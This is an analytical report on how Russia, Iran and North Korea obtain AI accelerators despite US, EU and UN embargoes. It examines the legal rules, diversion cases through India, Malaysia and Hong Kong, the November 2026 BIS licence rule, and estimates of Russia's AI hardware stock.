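# How Russia, Iran and North Korea obtain AI computing power, and what could still be denied them after a model theft

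## What the embargoes on Russia, Iran and North Korea forbid

The United States and its allies bar Russia, Iran and North Korea from buying advanced AI chips. All three still run some AI hardware. Some of it comes from resellers in transit countries, some comes from Chinese suppliers, and some predates the bans. Some of their computing also takes place on rented machines abroad.

How much computing power Russia, Iran and North Korea have, and how they get more, would matter if one of them stole a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Such a model is a very large file that a thief can copy, but the thief would still need machines to run it on. Other governments would want to keep those machines from the state that stole it, but they might find that they had already used most of the legal means of doing so.

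Much more evidence is available on Russia, including years of customs records and a good deal of investigative work, than on Iran and North Korea, which are covered only by scattered reports. Claims about Iranian and North Korean hardware therefore deserve less confidence throughout this report.

### Chips, training and weights

Running a neural network means doing a very long series of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions quickly, while an accelerator does thousands of simple operations at once and reads its numbers from fast memory mounted beside it. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B300 are accelerators, as are the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. Data centres rarely install them singly, and they are usually sold in eight-GPU servers, each containing eight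 linked accelerators. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, because the chips were first made for video games. "Compute" is common shorthand for the computing power available to someone for training or running AI models.

Running one copy of an AI model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. In training, a developer starts with a network of random numbers, feeds it enormous amounts of text, and has the machines adjust the numbers slightly after each error. For a frontier model, this occupies tens of thousands of accelerators for months. The finished numbers are called the model weights. In inference, the machine multiplies a question through these weights and produces an answer piece by piece.

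A thief who copies a model's weights therefore avoids the cost of training it, but still needs inference hardware, which nobody can copy over a network.

Few firms can make AI accelerators. Nvidia designs its accelerators, but TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of leading-edge lithography machines, and on American suppliers for much of its other equipment. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply nearly all the fast memory that accelerators use. Feldstein and Brauer (2024), in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, put Russian factories at the 65-nanometre generation of chipmaking, about fifteen years behind the United States. A state in that position has to import its accelerators, which is why export law matters so much.

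### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department administers. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry a classification number. The list includes accelerators and the servers that hold them. Goods that are subject to the regulations but not on the list, including most consumer products, are labeled EAR99.

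BIS claims authority even over a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan through a dealer in Malaysia and never enters the United States. It relies on the foreign direct product rule, which makes certain foreign-made goods subject to American law because they were made with American technology. BIS's summary table *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out two ways for a good to qualify. It may be the immediate product of US technology or software, as when engineers lay out a chip with American design software. Or it may come from a plant whose essential equipment, which includes testing equipment, is itself a product of US technology.

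A destination test also applies. There must be "knowledge" that the item is going to the country in question, or into another controlled product that is going there. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a dealer cannot avoid the test by deliberately not asking.

BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), published a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, introduced one direct product rule for Russia as a whole and a stricter one for Russian "military end users". An Nvidia H100 meets the product test on two grounds, because Nvidia designs it with American software and TSMC makes it with American machines. As written, the rule also covers a Huawei Ascend chip from any Chinese plant that makes it with American tools. Sending one to Russia would then require a US licence, though a Chinese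 exporter seems very unlikely to apply for one.

The rule deliberately exempts exports from countries that have committed to substantially similar controls, on the theory that those countries' own laws will restrict the exports. For Russia, these are broadly the members of the sanctions coalition. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, lists the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among them.

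### Russia, Iran and North Korea in the legal texts

The main provision for Russia and Belarus is *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of its regulations. Under the July 2026 text, an exporter needs a licence to send either country any item on the control list. Separate schedules extend the requirement to industrial goods, luxury goods and several kinds of business software that are not on the list. BIS reviews applications under "a policy of denial".

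The exceptions are narrow. BIS reviews licence applications case by case if they involve goods for flight safety, humanitarian needs or space cooperation between governments, companies winding down their Russian business, or local subsidiaries of American and allied firms. A Russian company seeking accelerators for a data centre fits none of these exceptions. If the buyer is on the list of military end users, the licence requirement extends to any item made with the relevant American technology, and BIS refuses every application.

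The EU imposes similar restrictions through different legal means. Council Regulation 833/2014, which the EU adopted after the annexation of Crimea and has widened many times since February 2022, prohibits outright the sale, supply or export to Russia of dual-use goods and a long list of other technology, including electronics and computers. The ban also covers brokering and technical assistance. The regulation has no full counterpart to the American direct product rule. Risinger and colleagues note that American controls have global reach, whereas those of other jurisdictions require a link to the jurisdiction, such as the involvement of an EU company.

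Iran has been under embargo for much longer. The US Treasury enforces a comprehensive ban on trade and investment, and BIS adds its own licence requirements. According to eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran*, BIS considers applications case by case if they concern humanitarian needs or the safety of civil aircraft, and licences for other purposes "generally will be denied". No licence exceptions are available.

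Iran is also subject to its own direct product rule, which Congress had BIS revise in 2024 through the No Technology for Terror Act. According to BIS's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024), the Act's sponsors wanted to keep American technology out of weapons, especially drones, that threaten US troops and allies. The rule now covers listed electronics and computers, and it applies whenever the Government of Iran is knowingly a party to the transaction, even if the goods are going to another country. It therefore covers a server that a front company buys for Tehran and installs in a data centre in a third country.

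American export controls on North Korea are in one respect less strict than their reputation suggests. BIS's *North Korea export controls* lists only food and ordinary medicine as exempt from the licence requirement, but the stated policy is to review applications case by case, with a general policy of denial for arms, luxury goods, items of use in nuclear or missile programmes, and certain other entries on the control list. The United States also has no direct product rule specific to North Korea. Advanced chips made abroad fall under the separate rule for advanced computing, but an older foreign-made processor may fall outside American law altogether.

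The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), adopted after a North Korean ballistic missile launch, closes that gap on paper. It obliges all member states to prohibit the direct or indirect supply of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". HS codes are the international customs classification. Chapter 84 includes computers and chapter 85 includes integrated circuits, so the two chapters cover a server and the chips inside it. The codes are not limited to industrial goods, and the paragraph's only exemption is for spare parts for civilian passenger aircraft, though the word "industrial" could be read as narrowing the ban. The ban applies regardless of where the goods come from or whose technology is in them. The resolution binds China and Russia, both of which voted for it.

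The UN's prohibitions on North Korea remain in force, but the Security Council's Panel of Experts no longer helps monitor them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired at the end of April. Later that year, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team outside the UN. It publishes reports but has no Security Council mandate.

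In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany completed the "snapback" procedure of the 2015 nuclear agreement, which restores the earlier UN sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China refuse to recognise the result. This dispute matters less for AI hardware, because the restored resolutions cover arms, nuclear technology and missile technology and contain no general ban on computers. There are no comparable UN sanctions on Russia, because it can veto them in the Security Council.

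### Why another listing would add little

These rules differ from the better-known chip controls on China, which are based on performance. The United States sets thresholds for computing power, requires a licence for chips above them, and has changed the thresholds repeatedly since October 2022. Nvidia has designed products to fall just below them. In the direct product rules as BIS published them in April 2026, the rule for advanced computing applies to a handful of classifications defined largely by performance, while the rule for Russia applies to goods under any classification on the list. An ordinary laptop processor can generally be exported to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but exporting it to Russia requires one, which BIS will almost certainly refuse.

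Export licence applications for Russia and Iran are refused by default, and the American licence requirement and UN ban have nearly the same effect for North Korea. A government that responded to a model theft by barring the thief from buying accelerators would therefore repeat a ban already in place. New laws could still help if they targeted others, such as dealers in transit countries, the banks that take their payments, or the owners of data centres that rent out computing power.

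"Compute denial" means any measure that keeps a state from having or using compute, and it can take four forms. The first two are denying hardware and denying remote access. The embargoes deny hardware, which stops new accelerators from arriving but leaves a country's existing stock in place. Denying remote access stops the country's users from working over a network on accelerators in someone else's territory. Export rules fit this badly because the customer imports nothing, and the law on cloud services is a separate subject.

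Denying upkeep and replacement means withholding spare parts, repairs and software updates so that the existing stock wears out. Much of the legal basis for this already exists. BIS makes no exception for replacement parts going to North Korea, even for medical devices, and under eCFR § 746.8 the exception for software updates in Russia covers only certain subsidiaries and joint ventures of American and allied companies. The last option is to destroy the existing stock by sabotage, cyberattack or military force, which falls outside export regulation and has much greater costs and risks.

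### What a rule forbids and what enforcement prevents

Russia's imports of ordinary semiconductors since 2022 are the best available test of how much of this prohibited trade is actually stopped, although two honest measurements of those imports can give very different results.

Late in 2022 the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%. In the same weeks Reuters and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined customs records bought from three commercial providers and found that the declared value of Russia's chip imports had "risen sharply". The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* reported both findings. Computer components and electronics worth $2.6 billion reached Russia between April and the end of October. At least $777 million of these goods were products of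 American companies such as Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments. All three said they had stopped shipping to Russia.

Later work shows the same split. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, made two counts of the integrated circuits under the four customs codes that the coalition treats as its highest priority.

| Source of the figures | Before the invasion | In 2022 and 2023 |
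|---|---|---|
| Exports to Russia as other countries report them | About $80–100 million a month | Two to three times lower |
| Imports as Russian customs recorded them | About $50–150 million a month | About $200 million a month in mid-2023, with peaks near $300 million |

The two rows measure different things. Reported exports leave out goods that traders declared for another destination, and several transit countries report late or not at all; the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures. Russian customs officers record what arrives, whoever sent it, so their records are better evidence of whether chips got through.

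Kossek and Stewart also found that the value of these imports climbed while their net weight slipped slightly below its pre-war trend. Russia was paying a good deal more for somewhat fewer chips, by weight, which is a real cost but far from a 70% cut. Feldstein and Brauer likewise conclude that supplies dropped steeply in 2022 and then returned to their pre-war level, with 98% of components coming through third countries.

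Less is known about the period since then, because complete Russian customs records are unavailable after 2023. Risinger and colleagues therefore rely on what Russia's trading partners report. They find that imports of 50 types of war-critical goods, including chips, fell by more than half in value over an extended period, and that about 75% of what remains comes from China. They say this method undercounts imports, and what happened with the earlier figures is a reason to take that warning seriously.

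Their most telling case is India. In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of one group of these goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association with a barely veiled threat of secondary sanctions, which penalize third-country banks that handle such payments. Risinger and colleagues attribute part of the fall to Russia and India's efforts to balance their trade at the time. But American export law was much the same in both months, and the obvious difference was that Indian banks now risked sanctions.

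Trade in ordinary chips is an imperfect guide to trade in accelerators. Ordinary chips are small and cheap, distributors stock them worldwide, and Russia can use a part made for a dishwasher in a missile. An eight-GPU server weighs more than a hundred kilograms, costs as much as a house, and comes from one of a few manufacturers, who might be expected to know their customers. Customs also classifies these servers as computers, so the totals for integrated circuits in the table above do not include them.

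## Restricted AI chips resold into Russia

Russian companies have obtained restricted accelerators since the embargo began. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, a month after the United States imposed the embargo, and the H200 and B300 came later, so no Russian buyer could have stocked up on them beforehand. Russian cloud companies now rent out H100s and H200s, according to *ИИ разгоняет ускорители*, an article in the Moscow business daily Kommersant. Unless those chips are in data centers abroad, someone brought them into Russia after the embargo began.

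It is much harder to say how many came, and whether they are still coming.

### Diversion, parallel import and smuggling

Journalists tend to call this whole trade smuggling, but the law distinguishes between several practices.

Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the licensing authority. A company in Kuala Lumpur diverts a server if it tells the distributor that the server is for a local data centre and then sells it to Moscow. Transshipment, or routing goods through a third country, is ordinary commerce, but it becomes a way of diverting goods when a trader hides their real destination.

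Parallel import means importing branded goods without the maker's consent. In many countries the maker can sue the importer. Russian law has allowed it for listed goods since 2022, when foreign brands were leaving and the government wanted their products to keep arriving.

Smuggling, in the strict sense, means taking goods across a border in breach of customs law, usually by hiding them or describing them falsely.

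A server can be contraband under American law but a legal import under Russian law, and it may cross every border on its way with accurate papers. Outsiders can study the trade partly because a trader who breaks only American law has little reason to lie to Indian or Russian customs officers, and his declarations end up in commercial databases that journalists can buy.

### From a lawful sale to a Russian data centre

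Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server makers and partners such as distributors. Suppose a distributor in Malaysia buys an eight-GPU server from an American manufacturer. Until November 2026 the sale needed no American licence in practice, and it was legal unless the seller had "knowledge", in the broad sense described earlier, that the server would go on to a forbidden destination.

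The distributor then sells the server to a local trading company. If that company already plans to send it to Russia and conceals the plan, the trading company is breaking American law. The distributor is liable only if it knew of the plan or chose not to ask. Each further resale puts another company between the original seller and the eventual buyer, which makes it harder to prove that the original seller knew where the server was going.

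The trading company then ships the server to Russia, either directly or through Hong Kong. Both routes require an American licence that the company does not have. The United States has treated Hong Kong like mainland China for export control purposes since December 2020, so sending a B300 server to a Hong Kong warehouse normally breaches American rules even if no Russian buyer has made an offer for it yet.

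Whether the exporter also breaks local law depends on the country. A trader in Germany, Japan or Taiwan would, because those governments have their own bans on exports to Russia. India has not joined the sanctions. In Malaysia, it depends on local permits and on what the exporter declares. Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of these chips, according to *WP*, The Insider's Russian-language account of a Washington Post report from Shenzhen's electronics markets.

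The last company in the chain, the Russian importer, declares the server and pays the duty. It breaks no Russian law if the product is on the parallel-import list. American officials would regard the importer as a party to the violation, but they cannot arrest anyone in Moscow. They and their European counterparts can sanction it, which hurts it only to the extent that it needs foreign banks and suppliers.

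American law is often the only law broken when the server leaves for Russia, and the people breaking it live where American police have no powers. Washington therefore has to rely on threats to third parties, mainly banks, manufacturers and the governments of transit countries.

### A pharmaceutical company in Mumbai

The largest reported case went through India. GZERO Media, citing a Bloomberg analysis of international trade data, reported that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024. If each server held the usual eight H100s, the sales included more than 8,000 of the chips.

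Trade data can be wrong because traders enter the descriptions themselves and customs officers seldom open a crate to check the processor. The records also show the importer, who may resell the goods. In this case, though, errors in the descriptions probably understate the shipments of restricted chips. A trader evading sanctions might describe an H100 server as an ordinary computer, but would be unlikely to put the name of a restricted product on a shipment that did not contain it. The Mumbai case is the best public evidence that data-centre accelerators have reached Russia in bulk.

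The US direct product rule still applies to an H100 after it reaches India and covers anyone who sends it on. American officials cannot make an Indian court enforce the rule, but they can bar the reseller from buying American goods or using dollars, and they can warn its bank. GZERO Media correctly commented that India isn't held to US sanctions, but it was too pessimistic in saying it was unclear what recourse Washington would have unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen.

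The dates fit the sudden drop that Risinger and colleagues found in India's sales of other electronics to Russia in September 2024, after the American warning to Indian banks. Their figures do not cover servers, so neither data set can confirm the other. But together they suggest that India was an unusually easy route for a few months in 2024, and that traders who used it then may have had trouble later.

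### The 80 servers that Foshan Runli offered

Several Chinese firms claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. The article summarises an analysis by Bethany Allen of WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies. The best-documented offer of newer hardware comes from one of these resellers, Foshan Runli Technology in southern China. It has run a Russian-language Telegram channel since July 2023, and WireScreen counted dozens of advertisements there for restricted chips since November 2025.

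On 15 September 2026 Runli advertised one server with eight B300s, in stock in Malaysia and deliverable to Russia. On 12 October it offered 80 B300 servers, also in Malaysia, and proposed sending them to Hong Kong and from there to Russia or any other country by arrangement. The same day it also listed two Lenovo servers with eight H200s each.

Eighty servers would hold 640 of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators. But WireScreen could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped a restricted chip, and Runli may never have handled the 80 servers. The trade records WireScreen used show Runli supplying Russian companies with chips and servers for three years, partly from Hong Kong, but they do not show who made the processors. One customer was PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics company that says it supplies equipment under state defence orders. The EU sanctioned PSK Patriot in October 2026.

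Runli was probably acting as a broker in October, advertising servers that belonged to someone else or that it hoped to find once it had a buyer. TechRadar values the offer at about $80 million, using a price of $1 million a server that Reuters reported from China in April. At the prices Shenzhen traders quoted in November, it would be worth about $240 million. A small reseller with an Alibaba storefront is unlikely to own that much contraband, and even less likely to advertise it on Telegram if it does.

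### Other evidence that is weaker than it looks

The Washington Post's reporters also heard about Russian customers in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* names the seller, Jason Cheng, and says he counts Russians and Iranians among his clients. According to The Insider, a seller told the newspaper that such customers had been buying Nvidia chips for four or five years. This testimony is first-hand, and the seller had no obvious reason to invent Iranian customers. But "Nvidia chips" includes gaming graphics cards, and four or five years ago the H100 was either new or not yet on sale. Traders also show the goods only after a prepayment, so a quoted price does not prove that the machine exists.

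There is good evidence of demand, at least. Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, recently published a message in which a Chinese factory asked an American computer company for H100 and H200 cards on behalf of Russian customers. The company reportedly answered, "We would be arrested and imprisoned if we sold this to you." Russian buyers evidently want the chips enough to approach sellers in the United States through intermediaries, even though the law is easiest to enforce there.

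Ukrainian officials have found an Nvidia Jetson Orin among more than 5,000 foreign components taken from Russian weapons. A Jetson is a module that runs a modest neural network inside a robot, camera or drone. It cannot replace a data-centre accelerator, and it is small enough to hide in a coat pocket. The find shows that Russia's arms industry can obtain a small Nvidia product, but it does not show whether anyone in Russia can obtain enough eight-GPU servers to fill a data-centre hall.

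Statistics on Russia's general chip imports create a similar confusion. WireScreen cites an estimate that China supplies 88% of Russia's advanced chips by value. TechRadar traced this estimate to a 2024 report by Chris Miller, which described chips Russia acquired in the first half of 2023. The figure is more than three years old and mostly covers ordinary semiconductors.

The New York Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024, and found more than 6,000 companies that together sent almost $4 billion worth. Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*, an account of the investigation, reports that many of the suppliers had registered at one Hong Kong address, though its headline attributes the whole sum to that address. The chips it mentions, from AMD, Texas Instruments, Micron and Intel, are ones that Ukrainians find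 in Russian weapons. Still, the shared address helps explain why blacklisting individual sellers achieves so little, since an owner with dozens of companies in one office loses little when one is blacklisted.

The public evidence that data-centre accelerators reach Russia consists of trade data, advertisements, interviews and statements by Russian vendors. Court records would be much stronger evidence, because prosecutors can seize messages, invoices and the machines themselves. Fortune (2026) described a growing list of American smuggling cases in May, but the prominent cases over accelerators concern China. Its discussion of Russia is about commodity-level chips in cruise missiles. The investigation of Megaspeed also concerns China. American and Singaporean authorities suspect the Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips, which it denies.

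### The licence rule of November 2026

Runli's offer depended on dealers being able to hold restricted servers legally in Malaysia. A new American rule removed that advantage on 19 November 2026.

BIS released the interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, three days earlier. Much of it deals with data centres that rent out computing power across borders, but it also changes the law on physical shipments. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced accelerators to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. BIS chose these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", a phrase from the rule quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The Secretary of Commerce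 can add other countries.

The requirement covers the accelerators and servers that BIS lists under classifications 3A090 and 4A090, and related software and technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Buyers and end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can keep building data centres in Malaysia, while a local trading firm has to apply.

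The word "within" matters most for resellers because it covers a change of user or owner inside a country, such as a sale from one Malaysian warehouse to another. Previously, to act against such a sale, American officials had to show that the seller knew the server was bound for China, Russia or another forbidden destination. Now selling without a licence is itself a violation, which is much easier to prove. The rule also applies earlier, when the server may still be with a company that values its business with American suppliers.

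Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. This exemption did not cover servers sitting in a warehouse, so it would not have helped Runli. On the day the rule took effect, Runli warned its Telegram followers that servers held in Hong Kong or Malaysia might no longer be legal to re-export, though TechRadar points out that shipping them to Russia had never been legal.

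The rule leaves some large gaps for Russia. India, where the biggest known case took place, is not among the five countries. Holland & Knight describe a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, another transit country for Russian trade, but BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of approval. The rule does not change how American law treats servers that are already in Hong Kong. Dealers who were willing to break earlier American rules may also be willing to break this one.

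Much depends on the governments concerned. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that his officials were investigating alleged re-exports but that he had seen no documentary proof. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, but he warned data-centre operators to follow American rules if they wanted to stay in business. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, and could still amend the text.

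BIS wrote the rule with China in mind. Its effect on Russia depends largely on whether Russian buyers get their chips from the same diverted supply as Chinese buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It was studying shipments to Chinese users, but Hong Kong resellers who offer Nvidia hardware to Russians may buy from the same supply, though this is unproven.

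### Russian servers with foreign chips inside

Some of the accelerators in Russia arrive in foreign-made servers, and others end up in Russian-branded ones. Yadro, Aquarius, Kraftway, Delta Computers and several other Russian companies make AI servers. Stanislav Yezhov of the software company Astra Group acknowledged that all of these servers run on foreign GPUs in *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов*, an article on the Russian technology news site CNews.

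State purchasing rules encourage this arrangement, and a server can evidently qualify as Russian even if its most important parts come from American companies. A St Petersburg city agency recently signed a 610 million rouble contract for servers and storage, under tender terms that allowed only equipment on the official register of Russian industrial products. The order includes Yadro's G4208P G3, which the government added to the register in September 2025. The server has two Intel processors and room for up to eight accelerators, and the manufacturer lists the H200 and the A100 as compatible, according to CNews' *На закупку российских GPU-серверов на процессорах Intel направили сотни миллионов из бюджета* (2026).

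A list of compatible cards shows what a system's slots, power supply and cooling can support, but it does not establish that the maker has any H200s. Delta Computers has advertised a system with up to 20 H200s, well above the usual eight, but that figure is likewise the system's capacity. Confirming that Delta has sold a full one would require a delivery record or a customer willing to talk, and no public source provides either.

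Public tenders are better evidence of intent than advertisements because a buyer has committed money. CNews reported that after a tender in October 2025, the organisers of a new supercomputer in Lipetsk, a city south of Moscow, chose machines from the American company Supermicro over a rival bid based on Chinese Gooxi servers. The tender result does not show that the machines arrived, but it does show that more than three years into the embargo, a Russian buyer was still confident enough of obtaining American hardware to plan a supercomputer around it.

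Selectel, a Russian cloud company, offers B300 and H200 servers for rent on its sales page *Аренда серверов с GPU* and promises a large stock that is always available. Selectel probably owns at least a few, since it would be awkward to advertise servers it didn't have, but a sales page isn't good evidence of how many.

### How many servers still reach Russia

According to data from a company called Kodik, parallel imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times grew from two months to six. CNews published the figures on 27 November in *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).

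If that figure is correct, the embargo on AI hardware was leaky two years ago and now blocks nearly all of it. But CNews got the figure from Oberon, a Russian supplier that is itself looking for new sources of servers, and the article does not explain how Kodik counted the imports or whether a "GPU server" has to contain a data-centre accelerator. Oberon also benefits if customers believe that servers are scarce and that they need a well-connected supplier.

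The 2024 figure is credible, since the Mumbai company alone reportedly sold more than 1,000 servers in five months of that year, but the 2026 figure fits badly with Runli's advertising. If only tens of GPU servers reached Russia that year, Runli's 80 were either nearly all of them or not among them. This is another reason to read the October offer as a sales pitch.

Estimates of spending in 2025 suggest a much larger market. Alexander Bakulin, the commercial director of Yadro, estimated that Russian customers bought about 60 billion roubles' worth of AI servers that year, or roughly $700 million, excluding rentals, maintenance and upgrades. Fplus, a rival manufacturer, put the market at 30 to 40 billion roubles. Both companies sell these servers and benefit from the impression that demand is booming, and the wide gap between their estimates suggests that neither has good data.

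An eight-GPU B300 server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, according to an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. At the lower price, the whole 60 billion roubles would have bought Russian customers about 1,400 servers, with roughly 11,000 GPUs. The Fplus estimate would give 700 to 950 servers. The true number of top-end servers was probably smaller, because Russian buyers pay a markup and spend much of their money on lower-end cards.

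Reg.Oblako, a Russian cloud provider, told Kommersant that 46% of demand for its GPU servers is for configurations with no more than 24 gigabytes of video memory, about what a good gaming card has. About 27% is for 80 gigabytes or more, the class that includes the H100 and H200. A typical company rents between two and eight cards. Any Russian total for "GPU servers", including Kodik's, may therefore consist largely of machines that nobody would use to run a frontier model.

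Kodik and Bakulin may both be right. Bakulin was describing 2025, and Kodik gave figures for the years before and after it, so imports may have held up through 2025 and then collapsed. Kodik's figure also seems to cover only imported servers, while Bakulin's includes Russian-made ones. If a Russian factory imports accelerators as loose cards and fits them into its own machines, server imports can fall to almost nothing while accelerators keep arriving. The preference for registered Russian products gives suppliers a good reason to do this, and Fplus estimates that state buyers account for 50 to 60% of the market. No public source counts the loose cards, so Kodik's figure cannot show that accelerators have stopped arriving.

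The rental market offers a partial check on how easily Russian companies can get new servers. Reg.Oblako's average monthly bill for dedicated GPU machines used in AI work rose by 64% in a year, to 2.3 million roubles in the first five months of 2026. MWS Cloud, a competitor, told Kommersant that it also estimated growth at about 60%, but that the number of servers had not changed much. Cloud companies like to report growth, so MWS Cloud's remark about server numbers deserves some weight. Higher revenue from roughly the same number of machines is what one would expect if new servers had become hard to get, and it fits less well with the "always available" stock that Selectel advertises.

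Rising prices are weaker evidence, because sanctions are only one of the causes. MWS Cloud said that advanced GPU servers had become 30 to 50% more expensive and that the price of RAM had risen tenfold. Kraftway expected its production costs to rise by an average of 170% between 2025 and August 2026, and it also blamed memory, which has become more expensive for buyers everywhere. CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026) reports that another Russian supplier, Gigant, warns of a shortage of accelerators in 2027. Gigant attributes the shortage to demand from Russian companies and advises them not to delay their orders, though as a supplier it would benefit from that advice.

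China's grey market provides evidence on prices from sellers with no stake in Russian demand. An eight-GPU B300 server cost about $1 million there in April 2026, nearly double the earlier price, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Reuters' sources attributed the increase to strong Chinese demand and a crackdown on smuggling. By November, traders in Shenzhen were quoting $3 million to $3.4 million, and one said the price had been $2 million two months earlier.

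Nvidia also cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half in 2026, and it now requires tracking software from Southeast Asian data centres that want to become official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which cites the Financial Times. A Russian importer buying in Hong Kong or Shenzhen has to compete with Chinese AI companies for the chips that still get through. Some Russian buyers must have given up because the chips cost five or six times the American price, whether or not their bank would have processed the payment.

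Imports of complete servers have therefore probably fallen a lot since 2024, even if Kodik's "tens" is too low. The November licence rule cannot be the cause, because it had been in force for only eight days when CNews published the figure. Pressure on banks, Nvidia's restrictions and Chinese competition are more likely causes. If the rule works as intended, it will reduce the supply further. None of this affects the servers already in Russia. An H100 server that arrived in the summer of 2024 is little more than two years old and, with ordinary care, should run for several more years.

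## Russia's old supercomputers, its own chipmaking and Chinese accelerators

Export controls mainly restrict how many accelerators reach a country each year, not how many it already has. A state that bought heavily before an embargo could manage for years without new deliveries, while one that bought little would feel the effects almost at once.

Russia had bought relatively little AI computing power before 2022. Its largest AI machines were respectable for the time, but together they had less computing power than resellers may have brought into the country in a few months of 2024.

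### What Yandex and Sberbank had before the invasion

In November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, seven Russian machines were on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. According to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021), three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and two to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that also develops AI models. Moscow State University and the mobile operator MTS had one each. The Yandex and Sberbank machines make up most of the pre-war AI hardware that outsiders can count.

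Four of those five run on Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, one generation before the H100. Yandex's web page *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 A100s in Chervonenkis, the company's largest machine. ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) lists 1,088 in the second machine, and its *Lyapunov* (2021) lists 1,096 in the third, which uses A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

Sberbank's cloud subsidiary said only that its newer machine, Christofari Neo, had more than 700 A100s, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The exact number can be calculated from the machine's core count on TOP500, which includes both the ordinary processors' cores and the processing blocks inside each GPU. One of Nvidia's DGX A100 servers therefore has 992 cores: 128 in its two processors and 108 in each of its eight A100s. Christofari Neo has 98,208 cores, so it must consist of 99 servers with 792 A100s in total. The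 same calculation for the older Christofari, whose servers each hold sixteen of Nvidia's earlier V100 chips, gives 75 servers and 1,200 V100s.

Analysts often convert different chips into H100 equivalents so they can add them together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses this unit in its table of large GPU clusters, and its *GPU Clusters Documentation* lists V100s and A100s among the qualifying chips. A simple conversion compares Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion of these operations a second, an A100 312 trillion and a V100 125 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100 and a V100 as 0.126.

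The table applies those ratios. The Yandex dates come from iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site.

| Machine | Owner | In service | Accelerators | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sberbank | 2019 | 1,200 V100 | 152 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | December 2020 | 1,096 A100 | 346 |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | June 2021 | 1,592 A100 | 502 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | June 2021 | 1,088 A100 | 343 |
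| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 2021 | 792 A100 | 250 |
| All five | | | 5,768 | about 1,600 |

Sixteen hundred H100s would fill 200 eight-GPU servers. The Mumbai pharmaceutical company alone sold Russian buyers five times that much computing power in 2024, if the trade data on it are right. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder (2026), so the five Russian machines come to about one ten-thousandth of the total.

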